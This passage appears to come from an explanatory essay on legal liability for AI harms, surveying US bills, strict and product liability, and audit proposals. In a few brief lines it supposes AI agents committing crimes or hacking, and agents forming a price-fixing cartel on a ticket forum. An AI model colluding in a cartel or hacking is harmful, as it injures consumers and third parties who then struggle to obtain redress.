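Lawsuits can keep AI safe only if victims can win them. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, said that AI agents might do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". His claim is probably too strong for civil cases, because negligence law still applies. But the lawyer Donald Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence law is adequate if reasonable care cannot remove the risk. Reasonable care could not remove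 it in the ticket forum, where even monitoring would leave a 2% chance of a cartel each year.

Some members of Congress want to make lawsuits easier to win. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking. Hawley had announced a plan to hold developers responsible for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The plan roughly matches liability to what each party can control, but recklessness is harder to prove than ordinary carelessness.

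*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care. Paul Ohm also urged Congress, in Senate testimony, to adopt strict liability for developers. The non-profit Future of Life Institute (2026) supports it for catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems, because victims cannot see the design and safety decisions they would need to criticise. It adds that developers use contracts to pass liability to smaller firms that can do little to test or fix a model. If so, those contracts move the cost of harm away from whoever could prevent it most cheaply.

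The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill, would treat AI systems as products and let people bring product liability claims in federal court, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that a business that deploys an AI system could be liable for misusing it or modifying it without permission, but could ask a court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and solvent. Victims would therefore pursue the developer first, but would not necessarily lose their claim against the business if the developer had no money.

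Other proposals rely more on rules set in advance. Senators have discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, which Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) calls a duty of care. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that the government could also block unsafe models and that the draft would override state AI laws. Overriding state law could weaken lawsuits if it removed provisions like California's ban on blaming an AI system's autonomy. The draft Great American AI Act would require large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan.

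Trahan's involvement in both drafts shows that lawmakers can use both lawsuits and advance rules. Audits and incident reports can give victims evidence, while lawsuits can cover harms that lawmakers did not anticipate when writing the rules. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control in January. They are preparing bills on independent testing and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

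These proposals mostly cover companies that develop AI and the people or businesses that use it. A company that only ran the ticket forum might not be covered, even though it could prevent the cartel at the lowest cost under the first set of figures.
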